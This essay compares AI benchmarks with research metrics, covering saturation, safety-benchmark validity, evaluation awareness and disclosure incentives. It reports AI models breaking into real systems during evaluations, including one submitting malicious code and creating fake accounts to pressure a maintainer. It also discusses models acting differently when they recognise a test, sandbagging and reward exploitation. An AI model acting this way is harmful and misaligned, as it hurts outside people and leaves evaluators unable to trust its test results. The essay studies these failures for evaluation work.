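Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation across 60 benchmarks for language models. They took the difference between the best score, $s_1$, and the fifth-best, $s_5$, and divided it by the standard error of that difference:

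$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{\text{standard error}}, \qquad S = e^{-R^2}$$

The index $S$ is close to 1 when the scores of the top five models are too close to tell apart, and close to 0 when they are well separated. Akhtar and colleagues call a value of at least 0.7 high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it. Even among benchmarks released in the previous two years, 42.9% were already saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. This rise with age was not statistically significant.

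The count of 29 depends heavily on one assumption. To stop a few very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculated the standard error as if each test had only the square root of its number of questions. Suppose the best model scores 95% and the fifth-best 93% on 2,500 questions. Treating the test as having 50 questions gives an $S$ of about 0.84, which is high. With all 2,500, $S$ is about 0.0001, and the test separates the two models quite well. When the researchers used the full question counts, the order of the benchmarks stayed much the same, but only 18.3% of them stayed in the same category out of five.

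The index also doesn't distinguish between a test that models have mastered and one on which they are all stuck at a similar low score. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that saturation can be good news. If a test is valid and every leading model passes it, developers may have solved the problem. Citation counts have no equivalent endpoint, because they can always rise.

Keeping the questions private did not seem to delay saturation, but the evidence is weak because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. That result would not be surprising, because models can still improve at the tested skills even when secrecy prevents leaks.

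Scientists needed declarations and coalitions to challenge a metric that universities had written into their promotion rules. AI researchers often drop a benchmark because it has stopped being informative, even to the developers who lead on it. The Leiden Manifesto's advice to review and update indicators regularly is therefore less needed in AI, and reformers of AI evaluation may have an easier task than DORA's founders. They don't need to abolish an old test if they can have a better one ready when the old one stops being informative.

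Frequent replacement also has drawbacks. Developers can choose which new tests to advertise, whereas a journal with a poor impact factor can't switch to a different metric every year. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that the benchmarks developers highlight work less as standard measures than as "flexible narrative devices" for marketing. Many of these tests supposedly measure general knowledge or reasoning but consist mainly of mathematics and, to a lesser extent, science.

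Good new tests are also slow to build. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) explores whether evaluators could learn more from old tests by looking at how models reach their answers. The researchers took questions that the three best models of one half-year had all answered correctly. They then gave an AI judge pairs of transcripts showing how different models, including some from the next half-year, had solved these questions. Every transcript ended in a correct answer, so scores alone could not distinguish the models. The researchers used the judge's comparisons to predict how well the newer models would do on harder questions.

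For 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, the judge's comparisons produced an error 5.3 times smaller than assuming that each new model was as good as the average earlier one. The method was less dependable over a longer period. In mathematics and science, it did no better than that assumption in four of ten tests, and judges from late 2024 underestimated the first reasoning models, which worked through problems in a way that was new to those judges. Still, the approach is close to DORA's advice that committees read the work instead of relying on a number, except that another AI model does the reading.

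### Did benchmarks narrow AI research?

The differences so far mostly favour benchmarks. The main objection is that a test can rank models correctly and still harm the field, because researchers neglect whatever it doesn't reward. Koch and Peterson argue this from estimated publication rates for different machine-learning methods between 1993 and 2018. They found that work on deep learning, which uses large neural networks, began to grow rapidly in 2013. Research on the alternatives stayed roughly level, so their share of a fast-growing field collapsed.

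The turning point was AlexNet's victory in the 2012 ImageNet contest. Its design closely resembled a 1989 network, but its makers trained a much bigger version on graphics chips. After that, the safest way to publish was to start from the current winner and improve it slightly. Researchers paid less attention to whether a method was easy to explain or could learn from little data. Koch and Peterson point out that tables of final accuracy largely replaced plots of accuracy against the number of training examples, which had shown how efficiently a method learned.

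They call the result a monoculture, after the farming of a single crop. They credit it with AI's most dramatic progress and decline to say whether the field would have been better off without it. Their revised paper, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, adds that the narrowing reinforced itself. Deep learning beat other methods on accuracy, and because large networks are so hard to interpret, researchers had little except accuracy to judge them by.

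Benchmarks can explain only part of why AI research narrowed to one method. From 1987 to 2012, researchers competed on benchmarks while still developing decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian methods and neural networks. The field narrowed only when graphics chips and huge datasets gave neural networks an advantage, and when companies with plenty of both began to lead the field. Benchmarks made that advantage obvious and rewarding to pursue, but a field that judged work by peer review might have noticed it too.

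In *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026) are more worried about ideas whose value appears only later. They borrow the biological term exaptation, which describes a trait that evolved for one purpose and later serves another. For example, some jaw bones of mammals' ancestors became part of the ear. An idea can be reused this way only if somebody keeps working on it while it looks uncompetitive. Researchers who must beat the best score at once may abandon a new approach too early, because it has to compete with an old one that has had years of tuning.

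Their best example is machine translation. Researchers had tried neural networks for it by 1997, but statistical methods dominated until the mid-2010s, when better hardware, more data and better training methods let neural systems quickly overtake them. The LSTM, a neural network with a form of memory, also appeared in 1997 and for years received less attention than support vector machines before it powered voice assistants.

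These cases show delay, but it isn't clear how much of it the benchmarks caused. Neural translation may have scored badly in 2000 because it really was worse on the computers of the time. Both ideas also survived. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that didn't, and they compare their position to protecting species without knowing which will prove essential. That is a reason to protect some ideas that score badly, but it isn't a basis for deciding how many.

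Citation counts would also have undervalued the LSTM at first, since Lotfi and colleagues note that its paper was slow to collect citations. The two kinds of metric are alike in this respect, and the reformers' concern about unfashionable work applies to AI almost unchanged.

Lotfi and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but they suggest that conferences rank submissions in several ways at once and accept the best from each list. On a single averaged ranking, a paper that gets 9 out of 10 for novelty and 3 for performance scores 6 and would lose to one with 7 for both. With separate lists, both could get in. They also suggest choosing partly by lottery among papers of similar quality, as some research funders already do. Organisers would need perhaps a decade to learn whether the extra papers had mattered, and they would probably use citations to find out.

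## What carries over to AI safety evaluation

A higher score on a safety test may only mean that the model has become better at answering questions, including questions about safety, whereas a higher score on a transcription test usually means that the team has built a better transcriber. Construct validity, a major concern of critics of the impact factor and the h-index, therefore matters at least as much in safety evaluation.

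### Do safety benchmarks measure safety?

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for safety benchmarks that mostly measure general ability. Their title is their word for presenting a gain in capability as a gain in safety. They first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as MMLU and GSM8K, and rescaled each benchmark to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of benchmarks on which the models differ most. Each model's capability score is its total on that combination:

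$$\text{capability score}_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

Here $B_{ij}$ is model $i$'s rescaled score on benchmark $j$, and $w_j$ is the benchmark's weight. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation in the models' results.

Finally, they ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated Spearman's correlation between the two rankings. Without ties, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{m(m^2-1)}$$

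where $m$ is the number of models and $d_i$ the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. If five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, $\rho$ is $1 - 12/120$, or 90%. Ren and colleagues scored every test so that higher meant safer:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---:|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
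| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Giving replies that visitors prefer | 62.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. That standard is a little too low, because a combined score contains less noise than any single test. If the combined score captures 70.8% of the variation, a typical capability benchmark has a correlation of about $\sqrt{0.708}$, or 84%, with it. ETHICS and TruthfulQA still look like ordinary capability tests by this stricter standard, but Chatbot Arena is less clearly one.

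The negative figures are more worrying than the high ones because they mean that the more capable models were also more sycophantic. Ren and colleagues suggest that scores on tests of moral knowledge tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on that distinction without measuring whether it holds.

Even the choice of formula can turn a safety test into a capability test. Suppose model A always gives 90% confidence and is right 90% of the time, while model B always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time. Both are perfectly calibrated. The Brier score, which averages the squared gap between confidence and the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong), is 0.09 for A and 0.24 for B. Lower is better, so A appears better calibrated when it is only more accurate. In the study, Brier scores correlated 95.5% with accuracy, while another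 measure of calibration error correlated only 20.1%.

*The bitter lesson for AI safety research*, a companion post, reports a high correlation for around half of the benchmarks. The individual figures are rough. With 26 independent models, a correlation of 62% would have a 95% interval from about 30% to 80%, and models from the same family are not independent. A high correlation also doesn't prove that capability caused the safety score to rise, because newer models tend to be more capable and to have had more safety training. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good either. For example, a test that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero.

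The numbers come from 2024 models, such as Llama 3, and a developer that has since trained against sycophancy could have reversed that result. Anyone proposing a safety benchmark can still repeat the method on current models.

Ren and colleagues also found a case that resembles the history of the impact factor, though the comparison is an inference. BBQ, a test of social bias, includes questions with clear answers, intended for comparison with the ambiguous ones that reveal bias. Scores on the clear questions had a 76.8% correlation with capability. Google DeepMind nevertheless reported them as a safety result, much as committees judged individuals by impact factors despite Garfield's warnings.

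### Severity, exposure and broken code

Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and compared them with the methods engineers use to measure risk. They cite Goodhart's law and Campbell's law in arguing that fixed metrics invite gaming, so the link to older debates about measurement now appears in the safety literature itself.

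Of the 210 benchmarks, 170 test for risks that researchers already know about, using triggers fixed in advance. Another 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers only partly understand, and just seven go further. A developer could pass most of these tests and still release a model with a fault nobody had thought to look for. Only 72 of the benchmarks list the risks they leave out.

Most benchmarks also don't measure how severe a failure is. Yu and colleagues found that 166 benchmarks rely mainly or entirely on pass rates, and that only 36 distinguish levels of severity, 14 of them with a principled justification. Suppose that in 1,000 replies, one model is mildly insulting ten times and another gives working instructions for a nerve agent once. The second model has the better pass rate, 99.9% against 99.0%.

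Among their ten recommendations is a way to connect a benchmark result with actual use. Evaluators would multiply the share of harmful requests that a model does not refuse by how common such requests are:

$$\text{exposure} = (1 - \text{refusal rate}) \times \text{share of real requests}$$

Yu and colleagues illustrate this with refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an old model, and a public collection of chatbot conversations. Their inputs give these results:

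| Type of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused per 100,000 requests |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 |
| Hate or toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 |
| Violence or extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The paper gives figures equivalent to 1,150 for violence and 120 for sexual content. These don't follow from its formula and seem to be swapped. The general point still holds, because categories with fairly similar refusal rates differ in exposure by a factor of hundreds.

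An evaluator has to weigh severity as well as exposure, because exposure doesn't measure harm. One reply that encourages self-harm may matter more than 901 explicit stories. The formula also assumes that the test requests are about as hard to refuse as real ones, and that people won't make a request more often once they discover that a model fails to refuse it.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (Chu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether influential safety benchmarks at least have reliable software. It covered 31 benchmarks from November 2022 to November 2024 on hallucination (invented facts), jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and prompt injection (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). Two doctoral researchers independently tried to run the code, with up to four hours for set-up and debugging, and the study used the better result.

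Only 39% of the benchmarks ran without modification, and 16% had a flawless installation guide. Only 6% included ethical guidance, although some benchmarks contained successful jailbreaks that anyone could copy. These percentages appear to count all 31 benchmarks, including four with no public code. If so, 12 of the 27 with code (44%) ran without modification. When researchers have to repair a benchmark before using it, two teams may repair it differently and get scores that are not comparable.

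Chu and colleagues measured adoption by citations. The more cited benchmarks tended to have more prominent authors and code that ran, but their code was no better written by standard automated checks. The link with working code is encouraging, but popularity may be the cause, because the designers of a popular benchmark hear about faults sooner and have more reason to fix them. A safety team that picks a test because well-known people wrote it is using a shortcut similar to one in research assessment, where committees trust a paper because it appeared in a famous journal.

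### Models that recognise the test

An AI model can behave differently when something in its input suggests a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. This can make a safety score misleading even if the questions are secret, the marking is perfect and the developer is honest. Citation counting has no equivalent problem, because a published paper doesn't change when a committee reads it.

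Let $r$ be the share of test runs in which a model recognises the test, $f_1$ its failure rate in those runs and $f_2$ its failure rate in the others. The evaluator observes

$$f_{\text{test}} = r f_1 + (1-r) f_2$$

Suppose the model fails 2% of the time when it recognises a test and 20% of the time when it doesn't. If it recognises half of the tests, the evaluator sees a failure rate of 11%. If its successor recognises 90% of them and is otherwise identical, the observed rate falls to 3.8%. Users whose ordinary work doesn't resemble a test would still see a 20% failure rate from both models.

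An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) shows how hard it is to tell such explanations apart. In July 2026 the institute asked Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network in a cybersecurity exercise. The institute had left internet access on, and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. AISI said no harm resulted.

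One possible explanation was that the model treated everyone it met as part of the exercise. The institute tested this by replaying the scenario and telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person. According to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), this did not lower the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers separately asked the model about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A test of moral knowledge would have given it credit for that answer, which is a good reason to take seriously Ren and colleagues' distinction between knowledge and behaviour.

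Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also wrote more often that they were being tested. They may be safer, better at spotting a test, or both. An evaluator could look only at runs in which the model doesn't mention a test, but the model may still have recognised one.

Believing a situation is a test can also make behaviour worse. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the open internet. A model might reasonably attack a simulated company but leave a real one alone, in which case the test would overstate the danger. The AISI replay is evidence against this explanation for Mythos 5, but not for these four cases, which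 involved a different set-up. Evaluators therefore can't correct for a model's awareness of being tested by assuming that real behaviour is worse than test behaviour.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than the company believes. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects it to increase further in more capable models. Hidden tests and fresh questions work well against contamination, but they would help with evaluation awareness only if the new questions also looked like ordinary work.

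### No failures in a thousand trials

Nine failures in 43 runs is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval from about 11% to 35%. A small test can therefore reveal a common failure, but it is much worse at ruling out a rare one.

Suppose a model completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the chance of that clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that a 95% confidence limit still allows is the one at which this chance has fallen to 5%:

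$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. With no failures in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be about 0.3%, which at a million uses a day would mean 3,000 failures daily:

| Trials without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | Failures that rate would cause in a million uses |
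|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate may be zero. But if a single failure could be catastrophic, an evaluator may need to rule out a rate of one in 10 million, which would take about 30 million clean trials.

The rule also overstates how much an evaluator can learn from each trial. Near-duplicates add little here too, so 50 scenarios with 20 rewordings each may give a limit of about 6% instead of 0.3%. If the marking software catches half of the failures, the limit for 1,000 independent trials doubles to 0.6%. The calculation also covers only situations like those in the test. Most of the benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed use fixed triggers for known risks, so a clean record on them is little evidence of safety in other situations.

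Anthropic's search for incidents like the four break-ins illustrates the last two problems. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity evaluations and found three cases. It missed the fourth because it had overlooked a set of transcripts in which the model also had internet access. A larger random sample from the same collection would not have found it. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude checked again, finding the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

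Dividing the four incidents by 481 million transcripts would give a tiny but meaningless rate, because most of those transcripts probably offered no opportunity for a break-in. Finding all four known cases again also does not rule out that the scan misses many incidents, since a scan that catches only 47% of them would still find all four about 5% of the time ($0.47^4 \approx 0.05$).

Critics of the impact factor worry that a journal's average gives too much weight to an exceptional paper, and the Leiden Manifesto prefers measures that resist outliers. That preference would be bad advice for safety scores, because an average can already hide an exceptional failure.

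### When developers want a low score

Editors want higher impact factors and researchers want higher h-indexes, but an AI developer may want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities if a high one would delay the model's release or require expensive safeguards. Research metrics offer only a partial precedent for this incentive. Clarivate suppresses journals for excessive self-citation, so an editor who knows this has a reason to keep the journal's self-citation rate down, but no reason to make the journal look less influential.

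A developer can often get a low score easily without falsifying anything. The agent that solves 40% of tasks on one attempt and 92% on five would appear much less dangerous if its developer allowed only one. A developer can also give the model poor tools, write unhelpful instructions or stop the test early, all of which save money. The model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic takes this possibility seriously enough that the argument in its risk report starts with the claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

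OpenAI's proposal of November 2026 would tie restrictions to a measure of this kind. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that developers should compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each one, a model gives a probability to every possible next token. If $p_i$ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over $N$ tokens

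$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i, \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{\text{loss}}$$

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2. Better models have lower values.

The measure is attractive partly because it doesn't depend on which skills an evaluator remembered to test. Pachocki also regards prediction as the source of the general ability that other training methods harness. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes him predicting "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he didn't know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree not to cross certain limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

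Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the openness, published Anthropic's own losses and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that as a limit it misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Loss measures only pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. Reinforcement learning comes afterwards and trains the model to write code and solve problems, among other things.

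A Chinese commentary, 极客慢生活 (2026), in *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives figures from Kaplan's reply, which set loss beside Anthropic's internal index of general capability:

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 0.902–0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.902–0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902–0.904 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 was 12 points more capable. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. The post still describes the measure as highly useful, partly because pretraining has begun to improve quickly again.

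The easiest way to game the limit may be to change how the model divides text into tokens. Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 90. If it divides the passage into 130 tokens, its loss per token is 0.69, inside the range that concerned Pachocki. Another model that predicts the passage equally well but divides it into 100 longer tokens has a loss per token of 0.90. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a naive comparison would put Anthropic closer to any limit.

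Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this loophole, but evaluators would still have to choose which text to use. A developer could train less on that kind of text to keep its reported loss high, and an outside evaluator could counter this only with varied texts and access to the model before reinforcement learning.

Kaplan's objection about reinforcement learning is harder to answer. Ivanov estimated in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that, at a given level of perplexity, freely downloadable reasoning models gained capability 52% as fast as the best such models overall, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the same held for the leading closed models, a limit on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It might slow progress less than that, because developers who could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into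 everything else. They would also rely more on reinforcement learning, in which models can learn to exploit flaws in their rewards, and this is the sort of damage to the activity itself that Campbell warned about.

This use of perplexity resembles Goodhart's original case of central banks trying to control inflation more closely than any leaderboard does. Loss has been informative while developers were trying to reduce it, but that doesn't show how informative it would be once they had a reason to keep it high.

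Kaplan's objections are strong against perplexity alone, but Pachocki also proposed other measurements. How developers combine these would matter, because an average could hide a dangerous result on one measure behind a poor result on another. A rule that applied as soon as any one measure crossed its limit would be harder to evade but would cause more false alarms.

### Expert review of a risk report

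If safety scores are this fragile, the reformers' advice to put expert judgement above numbers looks attractive. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026, which covers February to July, is a good test of that advice. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the report raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Its misalignment section bases its argument on eight claims, some about the models and others about safeguards, and includes Claude's own review of the assessment.

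In October, METR, whose evaluations had caught models exploiting flaws in tests, published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026). The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

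A score could not have conveyed the reviewers' reasoning. Two companies might both deserve a rating of "low", one because its models are too weak to do much damage and the other because its safeguards are excellent. The first company's rating would go out of date as soon as its models improved. The reasoning also shows that the reviewers' agreement would lose its main basis if the models were hiding abilities or the tests had failed to bring them out.

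Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on the internal version of Anthropic's report. They could judge whether the report's conclusions followed from its evidence, but could not verify that evidence against the company's underlying records. The internal version also included examples that readers of the public version can't examine, and these led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

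More access did not remove the difficulty. On 5 November METR published two further assessments based on extensive private data. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI-driven research. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR and Anthropic's researchers had seen that evidence and were still very unsure how to interpret it.

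Critics also doubt the reviewers' independence. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close ties to the company and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. Baccini raised a similar worry about academic panels, although reviewers on those panels are often the candidate's rivals rather than friends.

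METR's published work is better evidence of independence than its office arrangements. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, on Anthropic's earlier report of February 2026, said that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The October review was not flattering either. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact that review but made no redactions, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions. The veto matters even if Anthropic never uses it, because a developer who can block unfavourable reviews could publish only the best of several, as some do with leaderboard scores. Readers therefore need to know about every review a company commissions.

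DORA could tell committees to read the papers because the papers are available, and a rejected candidate can show them to someone else. In AI safety, much of the equivalent material is private. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the field can't develop safety standards if it has to rely on opaque judgement. She doesn't think the existing numbers are good enough to replace that judgement, because outsiders can hardly tell whether training has simply taught models to game alignment benchmarks. METR's November assessment partly addresses the problem with a table of the important evidence that METR could and could not discuss. Readers still can't check the redacted items, but they can see which of METR's conclusions depend on them.

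## Who could make better benchmark practice stick

A developer that discloses all its model's scores may lose customers to a rival that publishes only its best ones. So both companies might believe full disclosure is better and still not practise it.

Suppose two developers have equally good models, and each can publish either an ordinary score or the best of many. If both publish ordinary scores, customers trust them and each company earns 10. If only one selects its best score, it appears to lead and earns 12, while the other earns 5. If both select, neither leads, and customers who have learned to distrust the scores spend less, so each earns 7:

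| | B publishes an ordinary score | B publishes its best of many |
|---|---|---|
| **A publishes an ordinary score** | A earns 10, B earns 10 | A earns 5, B earns 12 |
| **A publishes its best of many** | A earns 12, B earns 5 | A earns 7, B earns 7 |

A and B each earn 2 more by selecting, whatever the other does. So both select and earn 7, although each would earn 10 if neither selected. The payoffs are invented, but Singh and colleagues documented this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena.

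A promise to publish honestly doesn't change the payoffs in the table. A penalty makes honesty the better choice if its size, multiplied by the chance of getting caught, exceeds the 2 that a developer gains by selecting. If outsiders detect one case in ten, the penalty has to exceed 20, twice an honest developer's payoff. If they detect eight in ten, anything above 2.5 is enough. Better records of who tested what may therefore deter more than large fines. Developers also compete again with every release, so each could keep its promise for as long as the other does, but only if it can see what the other is doing.

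Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025), in *Gaperon*, a report on a family of French and English language models, analysed a similar game about contamination. Each developer $i$ chooses how far to mix benchmark data into its training, from $c_i = 0$ (not at all) to 1, and its payoff is

$$u_i = m(c_i - \bar{c}_{-i}) - \alpha c_i - \beta p(c_i) - \gamma \quad \text{if } c_i > 0$$

Here $\bar{c}_{-i}$ is the other developers' average, and $m$ is the value of scoring higher than they do. Contamination harms the model's general ability ($\alpha$), has a fixed cost ($\gamma$), and brings a penalty $\beta$ with probability $p(c_i)$. A developer that abstains avoids all three. Since it cannot control the others' average, its best choice is the same whatever they do. If contaminating is the best choice, all developers choose the same level and the first term becomes zero, leaving only the harm, the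 fixed cost and the expected penalty, so everyone is worse off than if nobody had contaminated.

For example, with $m = 10$, $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 8$, $\gamma = 1$ and $p(c) = c^2$, every developer chooses a contamination level of 0.5 and ends up with −4 instead of 0. Raising the penalty $\beta$ gradually lowers that level, to 0.25 when $\beta$ is 16. Above 16, developers stop contaminating altogether, because the remaining gain no longer covers the fixed cost.

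### Who uses the scores

Academics who judge colleagues by the impact factor are often judged by it themselves, and they sit on the committees that could stop using it. DORA could therefore ask researchers and their employers to change their own conduct. Many users of AI scores are customers, investors and journalists, who share no employer or profession and have signed no similar declaration. Their choices still matter to developers. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) cites evidence that models ranked higher on leaderboards tend to have more commercial users. Eriksson and colleagues mention an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to score highly on one benchmark, ARC-AGI.

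Even users who distrust the scores keep using them. The computer scientists in *The Trust Paradox* (2026) knew that fixed benchmarks encourage gaming and that people can manipulate votes. They still treated leaderboards as "weak priors", or rough filters for a choice that would otherwise overwhelm them. This is sensible for each user, but it also rewards gaming, because users may never try a model that ranks too low to pass the filter.

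### Conferences

AI researchers do have to satisfy one group of peers, the people who decide what the main conferences publish. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, renamed its Datasets & Benchmarks Track to Evaluations & Datasets for 2026. The track invites audits, negative results and critiques of existing tests, and papers do not have to beat an earlier score.

The NeurIPS call for papers requires anyone submitting a new dataset to give reviewers access to it and supply a machine-readable file describing it, including its limitations and biases. Authors whose main contribution is a benchmark suite or other reusable software must submit working code. The organisers can reject a paper without review if it breaks these rules. In 2026, according to the reviewing guidelines, they checked submissions after the deadline and rejected those that clearly lacked a valid description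 file. Reviewers also received an automated report on each dataset, with instructions to flag empty or placeholder entries.

This is real enforcement, because an author needs the conference's approval and cannot get it by promising to do better next time. But software can detect a missing file much more easily than a badly chosen task. And although the call requires code for a benchmark suite, the reviewers' checklist for papers on benchmark design only "strongly" encourages it and lets authors explain why they have provided none.

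The rules on access create a different problem because they let developers train on the questions. Datasets from accepted papers must be public, and reviewers may allow restricted access only in rare cases, for ethical or public-interest reasons. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, argue that publishing a test's questions makes it less valid, while publishing its procedures makes it more valid. NeurIPS could therefore let designers keep their questions hidden from the public and deposit them for reviewers to inspect in confidence.

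The next step would be for conferences to reject any paper that claims a new best score without stating how many versions and attempts its authors tried. This would affect researchers who need a conference's approval, but not companies that announce scores on their own websites.

### Leaderboard operators and benchmark makers

Arena can penalise companies directly by removing their models from its leaderboard, but some of those companies are also its customers. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reported in June that Arena's revenue had reached a rate of $100 million a year, up from $30 million in December. Arena earns this money by selling detailed evaluations, based on its users' judgements, to AI developers and other businesses. *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026) reports that investors valued the company at $3.1 billion in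 October.

Arena might lose a large customer by punishing a developer. Clarivate has less to lose by punishing a journal, because it sells its citation databases largely to universities and does not charge journals for an impact factor, although publishers buy some of its products too. Nothing in these reports suggests that Arena has sold anyone a better rank, and it has a strong reason not to, since businesses would stop paying for its evaluations if they thought developers could buy a better result. Commercial pressure seems more likely to affect the rules, such as how much private testing a developer may do.

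Arena has revised those rules since April. The version online in late October 2026, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires models to be available worldwide and drops a sentence that let developers choose a system prompt. Removal from the leaderboard is still a real penalty for a substitution like Llama 4's, but there is none for selection. Arena could make selection visible by printing the number of versions tested beside each score. It could also publish a list of removals with reasons, as Clarivate does for suppressed journals.

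Operators can also try to design rankings that are hard to game. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* compares a ranking based on many datasets to an election in which each dataset is a voter, and training on a dataset is like bribing that voter. In the worst case, no efficient algorithm can find the cheapest set of bribes that would put a given model first. This protection is limited because a rich developer can win without finding the cheapest set.

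The people who write benchmarks can also have conflicts of interest. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. According to *The Benchmark Trap* (2026), the two agreed to keep their partnership secret until OpenAI released its o3 model, and OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems. A written contract would at least have given Epoch AI terms it could enforce.

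Benchmark makers may accept such money because few others offer it. Esposito and Zhang point out that everyone who relies on a good test benefits from it, while its maker captures only part of the value. As an illustration, suppose that spending $I$ million dollars on a test's validity is worth $20\sqrt{I}$ million to all its users together, and that the maker captures a share $s$ of this. The maker then does best by spending

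$$\max_I \left( 20s\sqrt{I} - I \right) \quad\Rightarrow\quad I = 100s^2$$

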